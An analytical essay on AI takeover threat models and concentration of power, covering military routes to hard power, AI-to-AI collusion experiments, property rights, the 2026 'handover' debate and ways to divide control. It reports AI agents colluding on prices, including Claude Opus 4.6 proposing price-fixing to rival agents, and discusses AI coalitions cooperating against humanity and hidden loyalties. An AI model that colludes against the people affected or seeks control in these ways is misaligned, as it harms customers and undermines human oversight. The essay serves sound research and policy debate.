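In 2026, AI agents entered the computer systems of outside companies and public bodies several times without permission. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes such events seriously but doubts that they foreshadow a military takeover. Steckler, a former army aviation officer whose study of military AI found many barriers to adoption, describes three routes to hard power, which an AI system could combine.

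| Route | What AI would need | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Seize existing weapons | Control of drones and other machines that armed forces have automated | People operate most equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet |
| Build new weapons | Automated factories, or enough people willing to make the weapons | Factories take time to build and are hard to hide |
| Make armed forces stand down | A way to threaten or persuade leaders, perhaps through control of nuclear weapons | Subordinates still have to obey the order to stand down |

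Most of Steckler's evidence concerns the first route. The United States has more than two million troops, roughly 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and millions of small arms. Steckler, one company commander among hundreds, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly run narrow software rather than frontier models, and a person has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

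Before an AI system could take control of such a force, people would have to replace much of the force's equipment, which usually happens slowly. American nuclear command systems used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, until 2019. Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any single obstacle, but argues that it would have to overcome them all while people were becoming more alert to the danger.

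AI Frontiers agrees with him about nuclear weapons, calling it politically very unlikely that a leader would let a machine decide whether to launch, or even ask one for advice while considering a strike. The claim about advice is harder to accept now that so many American defence staff use AI for office work, because a president who never consults a chatbot might still receive a briefing written by one.

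### Whether the obstacles compound

Suppose a takeover has to overcome six obstacles, and each has a 30% chance of giving way. If they are independent, the chance that all six give way is

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007

or about 0.07%. But one event could weaken all of them. A major war might lead armies to automate, shorten their tests and give AI more authority at the same time. If such a war has a 20% chance of happening, and each obstacle has an 80% chance of giving way during it and a 17.5% chance otherwise, each still gives way 30% of the time overall. The chance that all six do is now

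0.2 × 0.8⁶ + 0.8 × 0.175⁶ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, which is 70 times as high. Steckler gives no probabilities, so these figures only show how much his argument depends on the obstacles being separate. Very capable AI could also weaken several at once, since a system that was good at persuasion and engineering might fool its testers, recruit helpers and design weapons. Having three possible routes increases the total risk further.

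The obstacles may also shrink over time. Steckler points out that some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, decades after machine guns had made them obsolete. But in 1944 the United States built more than 90,000 military aircraft. In an earlier study, Steckler expected a total war to remove most of the barriers to military AI.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) suggests that some obstacles could last because commercial AI succeeds partly thanks to the fairly orderly conditions in which companies work. War is uncertain and complex, which has frustrated ambitious plans for military automation since the Cold War. This applies more to fighting than to writing reports, ordering supplies or passing on messages, and an AI system that did those jobs for a whole army might gain power over it without flying its helicopters. If the system also controlled what officers read,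 it might persuade most of them to stand aside, as successful coup plotters have done, though it would have to keep them from talking to people who knew the truth.

Steckler's reply is therefore strong for today's armed forces, and probably will be for some years to come. It applies less to an army that had removed its crews and left a few machines directing everything else. But his practical advice is the same either way. He thinks dramatic takeover stories put off the officials who would have to act, and that many remedies for nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled military AI, would also make a takeover less likely.

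### Rival AI systems as checks

Companies and governments will run many different AI systems, although the takeover argument is usually made as if all AI systems were on one side. Bales points out that if no single system is dominant, people could ally with some against others. Even weaker systems under human control might narrow the gap in power between people and a hostile system enough to make an attack risky, and the hostile system might then choose trade over force.

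According to Mowshowitz (2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI proposes something similar in *Being Against Handoverism*. People would use AI to monitor AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones from becoming dangerous. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set.

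Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects such checks to fail. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he imagined 20 superintelligent systems with different goals, plus humanity. He argued that the 20 would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. The systems could establish trust by examining each other's code, but people would not understand the code well enough to join the agreement.

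The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how such trust could work between simple programs. Suppose two programs play a game once, and each would gain by betraying the other. Each can read the other's code before they play, and both contain the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise betray it". Neither owner can gain by changing their program, because the other program would then betray it. People can't make this kind of promise, because nobody can read a person's intentions from their brain.

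Today's AI models can't easily make it either, because even auditors who have a model's weights often miss a secret loyalty. More advanced systems might be better at this, or they might jointly build a new system, each check it, and then put their resources under its control. Bales mentions a coalition that signs a binding contract to seize civilisation and use it for every member's goals, but notes that this relies on strong assumptions about how powerful and well coordinated the systems are.

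Until the coalition won, people could still shut its members down. They could also reward any system that reported the plot, and one informer could expose all the others. For this to work, people would need a way to check the report and a reputation for keeping their promises to AI systems, which they have had little reason to build so far.

### Collusion in experiments

Experiments have tested collusion between AI systems mainly in markets. In a 2020 study, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. They learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any seller that undercut the others. Two sellers obtained about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned. The share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

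In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on the language model GPT-4 also arrived at prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. In early 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had AI models run competing vending machines in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to its three competitors that they all fix prices at $2.50 for most items and $3 for water, and they raised their prices.

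These systems colluded against customers, which lends some support to the idea that AI systems can cooperate at other people's expense without a human planning it. But they were pursuing profits for their owners, as instructed, in markets with few sellers and many rounds. A plot against humanity would require them to work against those owners, with much more at stake and perhaps only one chance. The fall from 85% to 56% also suggests that having more independent systems would make collusion harder, though it remained common with four.

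### Law, property and trade

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that people should rely more on shared law than on giving AI the right values. He reasons that AI systems that trade with each other will need property rights, contracts and courts. If people own property under the same laws, trying to rob them could endanger the arrangements that stop AI systems from robbing each other.

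Suppose people hold a share *h* of the world's wealth. By taking it, the AI systems would lose *v* in trade and spend *c* on the conflict. There is also a probability *p* that the theft destroys trust among the systems themselves, at a cost of *B*. Taking the property pays only when

*p* < (*h* − *v* − *c*) / *B*

If *h* is 10, *v* and *c* are each 1, and *B* is 50, shared law protects people as long as the systems put the chance of a breakdown above 16%. If trade with people were worth 6 instead of 1, that threshold would fall to 6%. People are therefore safer while their work is valuable, but it may not stay valuable.

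Yudkowsky's 20 systems could make *p* very small by agreeing that their rules protected only each other. Human societies have done this. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia gave that land to white citizens by lottery anyway, and in 1838 federal troops drove out most of the Cherokee who remained. The robbery didn't make Georgians' titles to their own farms less secure. Shared law protects a weaker group best when nobody can easily separate its property from everyone else's, as when people and AI systems own shares in the same companies.

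Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence, proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that some AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They compare people and misaligned AI to two sides that each fear attack. Suppose peace is worth 3 a year to each side. An attacker gets 5 if the other side is peaceful, which leaves the victim with 0, and each gets 1 if both attack. If they meet only once, attacking is better whatever the other side does. If they expect to meet again each year with probability δ, and a single attack ends the peace for good, peace is worthwhile when

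δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 50%

If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 4, the threshold falls to 25%. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems will trade only if they can keep what they earn and enforce their contracts. A right not to suffer cruelty wouldn't give them anything to trade.

However, the calculation assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. A system that expected to win outright could gain far more than 5 and would expect no retaliation. Trade could also become less valuable to it. Even if AI were better than people at everything, it might still gain by leaving some work to them, but their wages might not buy enough food. Property rights would therefore help most while AI systems were strong enough to be dangerous but not to be sure of winning.

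AI systems could also use these rights to gain hard power lawfully. If they owned 1% of the world's wealth, and it grew 20 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's with continuous compounding, they would own half in about 23 years. They could then refuse to sell people what those people needed. Legislatures could tax this wealth, or bar AI systems from owning weapons factories and data centres, if they acted before becoming dependent on the AI owners.

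Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, but an AI system could still direct a company on behalf of a human owner who approved whatever it proposed. The system would have a good deal of economic power in practice, though the owner could take that power back, at least until the company couldn't run without the system.

### The dispute over a handover

People might also give AI irreversible authority on purpose. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. As Mills describes their reasoning, once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to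 hand over authority would be irrational or even wrong. Supporters compare handing over authority to driving less once driverless cars are demonstrably safer.

Mills relied on unnamed sources for the employees' views, but also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a New York Times interview in February 2026, he said people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

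Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it were more efficient. He also accused Axios of confusing an AI system that governs society with one that completes a task. Axios stood by its report.

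Amodei supports giving AI some tasks but is wary of others. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write whole programs is clearly desirable in many cases. But he would consider slowing some uses to protect jobs, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He didn't say where the limit should be. In September, Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing.

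Amodei's rivals describe their position in similar terms. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and that Amodei used the same words about handing over governance. Amodei accused some chief executives, whom he didn't name, of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed about the slogans.

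Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had made part of this argument a month earlier. In a Harvard lecture that he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he urged his audience to reject the belief, which he considers widespread in the AI industry, that machines are bound to replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people in the industry hold it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). One example is an employee of a large AI company whom the writer Ruxandra Teslo met in San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), the employee calls permanent rule by AI "not my preferred outcome" but sees no other option once superintelligence exists.

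Nobody has measured how common such views are. Connor Williams cites Teslo's guess that 30–40% of people in AI safety support a handover. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz disagrees about Amodei and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

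Some people defend a handover. *'Handoverism'. Who Decides?* (Parekh, 2026) describes several possibilities from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. In one, an aligned AI system wins an election and becomes president. In another, every citizen has an AI representative that votes as the citizen would after thousands of hours of study. The two differ greatly in how easily people could reverse the handover. An AI president would hold only delegated authority if it had to face another election and elections stayed honest. Each citizen could overrule their own representative, but only if they still followed the issues closely enough to notice a bad vote.

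On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It called for "evolving limits" on this gap and for developers to have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability (quoted in Downes, 2026). Downes, a Canadian education researcher, thinks this amounts to having no limits. Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know people don't want to hand control to AI but have no better plan. He says the only real alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

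Both companies say that AI may take over tasks but must not take over government. That boundary is hard to maintain because authority over tasks can accumulate, as in the idea of gradual disempowerment. People could easily take back control of one driverless car, but they would struggle to take back a transport system if nobody had learned to drive. The problem would be worse with weapons. In a February interview with CBS, Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. A government could accept that argument and keep full legal authority over its weapons, yet become unable to switch them off.

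## How few people could end up in control, and the case for dividing it

Altman, Amodei and Wang all say they want people to stay in charge of AI. A dictator with an obedient automated army would technically meet that goal, so it also matters how many people are in charge and whether anyone else could remove them.

### When concentration is extreme

Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for extreme concentration of power. AI must help one actor or a small group gain power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become entrenched, so that it reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

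A company that sold AI to everyone and kept nearly all the profit would meet the first condition. 80,000 Hours points out that no company now earns even 1% of world output, so such a company would be new. But if a parliament could still tax it or break it up, as the US Supreme Court did with Standard Oil in 1911, its customers would still have a political say despite the money they had lost.

The monopoly is harder to classify if its owners also run politics from behind the scenes. An 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors on the coup report, includes a scenario in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe. Their power is entrenched only if voters could no longer remove them. Nobody would know whether voters could until they tried, and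 the oligarchs would be working to keep them from wanting to.

A dictatorship that uses AI to watch and repress its citizens meets the first two conditions at home. It doesn't disempower most of humanity, because no country has even a fifth of the world's people. Dictatorships have also tended to end. Spain, for example, held free elections in 1977, less than two years after Franco died.

Stead and Hobbs list five ways to entrench power, most of which block a way that dictatorships have fallen. Loyal AI could replace the generals and officials who might depose a leader. Automation could make strikes and mutinies useless, and a growing lead in AI could keep foreign rivals from applying pressure. AI systems trained on the leader's values could keep enforcing them after the leader dies. Finally, the country might come to depend so heavily on the regime's systems that nobody dared to remove them.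 A dictatorship with one or two of these protections could still collapse, but it is hard to see how one with all five would.

A dominant democracy is hard to classify. If the United States reached 90% of world output, American voters could still replace their president, and *k*, the number of people who must agree before anyone can use decisive force, might stay large. But about 96% of humanity would have no vote and no means of resistance. Stead and Hobbs allow a single country to be the actor that gains power, so this could count as extreme concentration even with a high *k*. The two measures differ because *k* depends on how many people are inside the group that can use force, while Stead and Hobbs also consider what happens to everyone outside it, who might not care much whether 20 Americans or 200 million had the final say.

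### The estimates

A pseudonymous writer, nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. Without those assumptions the figure is lower. Someone who gave superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it did, would get

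0.8 × 0.5 × 23% ≈ 9%

In many of the remaining cases, though, the danger would be that AI systems took control themselves.

Political leaders account for most of the 23%. In the two likeliest scenarios, either an authoritarian state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led only by the head of a company add up to only about 8%, mainly because governments can notice when one of their own companies is becoming a threat and stop it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's best models with one letter, which supports ranking company-led routes below those involving a head of government. The evidence for the autocratic route is more mixed, since China has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute but far more factories than any other country.

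The estimates are partly nonplus's gut feeling and partly the output of a simple model, whose inputs are gut feelings about narrower questions. Breaking a question into steps can expose a bad assumption, but it can also magnify small errors. If a route to power has four steps and each has a 50% chance, the route has about a 6% chance. Raising each step to 60% gives 13%, and lowering each to 40% gives less than 3%. Few people could say with confidence whether a president's chance of winning over an AI company was 40% or 60%, so nonplus gives wide ranges.

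The cut-off matters too. The Politburo that China's Communist Party appointed in 2022 had 24 members. A world run by that body would count, but one run by the party's Central Committee, with 205 full members, would not, even though life in Brazil might be much the same under either.

Another forum essay, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, puts the probability of a stable autocracy on the current path above 50%. In its simulation, the chance to prevent one disappears around 2027. A stable autocracy is a broader outcome than control by 25 people, which explains some of the gap. The rest probably comes from the authors' different instincts about how governments and voters will react, which neither essay can measure.

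Surveying many experts avoids relying on one person's instincts, but the questions have to be simpler. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's answers and can then change their own. The experts who rated "power centralization" gave it, on average, an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. The 95% interval for that average was 12% to 25%. With practical, affordable measures, the estimate fell to 11%. When all the experts were asked to pick their three greatest worries, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

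The experts who gave the 18% figure were rating a risk that includes unfair sharing of AI's benefits and rising inequality, not just a world dictatorship by 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean authoritarian lock-in, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is about what the AI industry spends on capital every five weeks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters in tournaments that used a threshold of around 800 million deaths gave probabilities of 0.01–0.35% for AI catastrophes by the same date. The survey is better evidence that experts rank concentration of power near the top of the list of risks than of how likely it is.

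The experts also thought that governments and developers of general-purpose AI bore the most responsibility for addressing these risks. The same groups would gain the most from concentrated power, which is the main reason to want other people to hold some of the controls.

### Ways to divide control

One way to divide control is to require several parties to agree before anyone acts, like a safe that needs several keys. Another is to give several parties their own AI so that they can resist each other. Shared keys raise *k* directly, but they let each group of holders block things the others need. Separate AI systems leave every holder free to act alone, so they protect only if the other holders can stop whoever misbehaves.

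An army or a power grid that buys its AI from several companies is harder for any one of them to coerce. If an army needs 60% of its systems to defend the country, two equal suppliers are not enough, because losing either leaves it with 50%. With three, it would still have 67% after losing one. But any two of the three could still cripple it by acting together, and all three might rent computers from the same cloud company or have trained their models on the answers of the same stronger model. Using several suppliers also does little to restrain a president who lawfully commands the army and controls all the contracts.

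A developer whose internal model is much better than any it sells could use that model to outwit its customers, its rivals and the government. A law could require the developer to offer outsiders any model that its own staff rely on. This would limit the power of the company's head and let independent researchers see how capable the best models had become.

The company could technically comply with such a rule while charging a prohibitive price or selling a slower version of the model. Even if it offered fair terms, it could still run far more copies than any outsider. It could also gain a large lead from a short delay. If AI had made research five times as fast, a 30-day wait before outsiders got the model would give the company as much progress as it used to make in five months. Some models are also too dangerous to sell widely, at least until other people have fixed the flaws those models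 can find. A government would therefore have to allow exceptions, and a company that wanted to keep its best model to itself would have a strong reason to call it dangerous.

**Approval by several parties.** A company might need agreement from its board, a regulator and a court before it retrained the model that runs a country's police drones. This limits whoever is in charge, whether a chief executive or a president. Requiring everyone to agree can also block good orders, as requiring a second signature on military orders can, so it is usually better to require only some of them to agree. Suppose each approver has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unreachable. If there are two approvers and both must agree, they let through 1% of bad orders but block 19% of good ones. If there are five and any three can approve an order, both figures are about 0.9%.

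Cryptography can make such a rule more than a promise. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key among five people so that any three can rebuild it. The method hides the key *s* in a curve,

*y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

and gives each person one point on it. Three points determine the curve, and therefore *s*, while two points fit a curve for every possible key and reveal nothing. If the key unlocks a model's encrypted weights, two corrupt officials can't use the model. However, the whole key has to exist inside some machine while it unlocks the weights, and whoever runs that machine may be able to keep a copy.

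A more ordinary weakness is that a leader could appoint the keyholders. If a president chose all five and each had a 50% chance of approving an unlawful order, three or more would approve it half the time, so the five would give no more protection than one alone. Keyholders chosen by a legislature, the courts and the opposition would be less likely to approve such an order together, but slower to agree about anything.

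**Sharing access with other branches and other states.** Davidson and colleagues want several parties to be able to prevent a coup. If the president's staff had AI that could draft, analyse and plan far better than any person, Congress, the courts and government auditors would need comparable AI to keep up. A judge could use it to find an unlawful clause in a 3,000-page order on the day the order appeared.

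This checks the executive, but a legislature that knows about an abuse may still be unable to stop it. In her interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI speed. A committee that learns of a plot in ten seconds may still need a week to hold a vote. If the legislature's AI runs on machines that belong to the executive or one of its contractors, somebody may also be able to switch it off before the vote. Separate machines and staff would cost more but be much safer.

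Countries could share power through a joint project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work, turned into a world government. In a private project, the AI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's own system of governance. If it obeyed the chief executive, the likely result is autocracy. If it obeyed the company's system of governance, the chief executive might still outwit the board or collude with it. OpenAI's board had trouble with a much smaller test in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If AI agents had been doing the staff's work, the outcome might have depended on whose orders they followed.

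Forethought therefore tentatively favours a project led by governments. That would deal with the 8% in nonplus's estimate but might add to the larger share that involves heads of government. A consortium of several democracies would help with both, because no single leader could give the orders. It could also include every country in the chip supply chain, so that the Dutch or the Koreans could withhold supplies if the Americans broke the agreement. But a country that hosted the data centres could seize them, and if the consortium did hold together, few powerful countries would remain outside to resist it.

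### What division costs

Dividing control among rivals gives each of them less time to be careful. Suppose several developers will each reach some dangerous level of ability at a random time in the same two years. The average gap between the first and the second is

24 months / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of developers. With two of them, the leader can expect to have eight months to test its system before anyone catches up. With five it has four months, and with 11 it has two. The leader may not use the time well, of course, and it may not know how far ahead it is. But a government that broke one large developer into five would be giving up some months of possible caution in return for a lower risk of domination.

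Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated competition between developers and states almost the same for severity as power centralisation, at 3.49 and 3.47 on a five-point scale, so they would not find it easy to trade one risk for the other. They thought practical measures would help more with competition, cutting its chance of catastrophe from 16.6% to 7%, compared with 18% to 11% for centralisation. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into such differences, because the experts may have imagined different measures. If the pattern is real, it slightly favours keeping several developers and regulating how they compete.

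Division also increases the number of people who could do great harm. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), compares widely shared AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. A million rifle owners can balance each other because each has a small, fixed amount of power, but the power of an AI system that can improve itself and invent weapons grows. Sooner or later somebody vicious would use such a system, and stopping that person might require watching everyone who had one. Whoever ran the surveillance would then hold the concentrated power that sharing was meant to prevent.

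The objection is serious if everyone has a superintelligent system, but much weaker if control is divided between a legislature, a court, two or three companies and some allied governments. These institutions could keep safeguards on their systems, and inspectors could monitor a dozen organisations without monitoring the whole population. The essay itself accepts that wide access to weaker AI, such as the next generation of open-weight models, might improve the world's chances.

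### Whether secure power improves its holder

The same essay questions whether concentrated power would be so bad. Its author thinks that most people are kind when they are safe, and that competition for power has made rulers cruel more than power itself has. Most people assume that a single ruler with a superintelligent servant would be a disaster, and the blogger cousin_it defends that view in a companion piece.

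No ruler has ever been safe. Overthrown kings were often executed, so kings fought rivals and suspected friends. Rulers also mistreated people for gain, as Leopold II of Belgium did in the Congo for rubber, and they were badly informed. In the late 1950s a party chief in the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that output later collapsed. A ruler whose AI supplied everything in abundance, gave honest advice and prevented every revolt would have none of these reasons to hurt people. Making everyone richer than a king would cost such a ruler almost nothing. The author expects that a ruler of average decency would become a better one over centuries of safety and reflection. The essay gives a 90–99% chance of a good or very good future under one ruler, and a 1–10% chance that the ruler would be someone truly horrible.

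Roman history offers this theory a little support. Augustus helped have hundreds of political enemies killed in 43 BC, when he was fighting for power, but ruled fairly mildly for decades after he won. Nero, however, began mildly and later had his mother killed and forced his old tutor to commit suicide. The author could reply that Nero didn't feel secure, but the same could be said of any cruel ruler, which makes the theory very hard to test before someone holds the power it describes.

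A ruler would also become secure only after winning control and keeping it while rivals were still dangerous, and the essay concedes that this period could be rough. Decisions made then might be hard to undo, particularly if the ruler had already trained the AI to protect them. Honest advice isn't guaranteed either. The author thinks a superintelligent adviser would flatter a ruler only if asked, and that few rulers would ask. But people who have just seized control of the world may be more likely than others to want flattery.

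Even under a generous ruler, everyone else would depend on that generosity. In Bales's terms, people could live well but have lost their influence over how civilisation develops. An unwise president leaves after a few years, but nobody could correct a permanent ruler who, for example, refused to believe that some AI systems could suffer. In their summary of the coup report on the forum LessWrong, Davidson and colleagues write that one person taking over the world would be very bad, and perhaps worse than an AI takeover.

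The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The essay's author thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one ruler, and much better if it answered to a democratic process. If each of five rulers independently had a 5% chance of being horrible, the chance that at least three were would be about 0.1%. But small groups don't always stay cooperative. After Lenin died in 1924, Stalin shared power with Zinoviev and Kamenev, then had them both shot in 1936.

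### The argument from moral diversity

Even a group of decent rulers might miss something important about what makes a future good. *The value of moral diversity*, published by Forethought, asks how many people should share control for the best chance of getting it right. Its simplest model sorts them into three types. Most are "easygoers", who want a good life nearby and don't care about distant galaxies. A few are "bodhisattvas", who have found the right values and want to use those galaxies to do as much good as possible. A few are "rivals", who want the same resources for something else. The value of the future is then

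*B* / (*R* + *B*)

where *B* and *R* are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. Nobody gets any value from the distant resources if neither type is present.

The essay also considers "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything. The table shows the model's results if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| People sharing control | Average value with no destroyers | Average value if one person in a million is a destroyer |
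|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

On these numbers, going from 25 people to 10,000 matters enormously, and going beyond a million is dangerous. Across its models, the essay puts the best number of people between 10,000 and a million, though its author suspects the true figure is higher because the models leave out other considerations.

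The case for dividing control depends on how rare bodhisattvas are, which the essay puts anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. At one in four, a group of 25 would almost certainly include several, and adding more people would help little. The model also treats the people in control as a random sample of humanity. Twenty-five officials from one president's administration would be much more alike, so they might bring no more variety than a handful of randomly chosen people.

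Two other arguments in the essay need fewer assumptions about who has the right values. One is that several people with different beliefs can challenge each other, while a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers. Most of that benefit comes from the first few dozen or few hundred people, provided they keep talking to each other.

The other argument concerns bargaining. Suppose everyone in control cares a little about some common good, such as ending disease, but values a dollar spent on it only a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on their own projects. A single ruler would spend nothing on the common good. If 1,000 people each agreed to pay a dollar, each would get back 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 dollar's worth and break even. With 2,000 people, everyone would gain. In general, the bargain needs at least 1/*m* people to break even, where *m* is the value each of them puts on a dollar of common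 spending. The people left out of power would also benefit, though they would have no say in the bargain.

The author thinks it fairly unlikely that one destroyer could succeed alone, because the others would see the danger and demand binding commitments first. For instance, they might refuse to let anyone send ships out of the solar system without inspections. Each holder would then be free to act alone in most matters but would need the others' approval for anything that could ruin everyone, which combines the two ways of dividing control.
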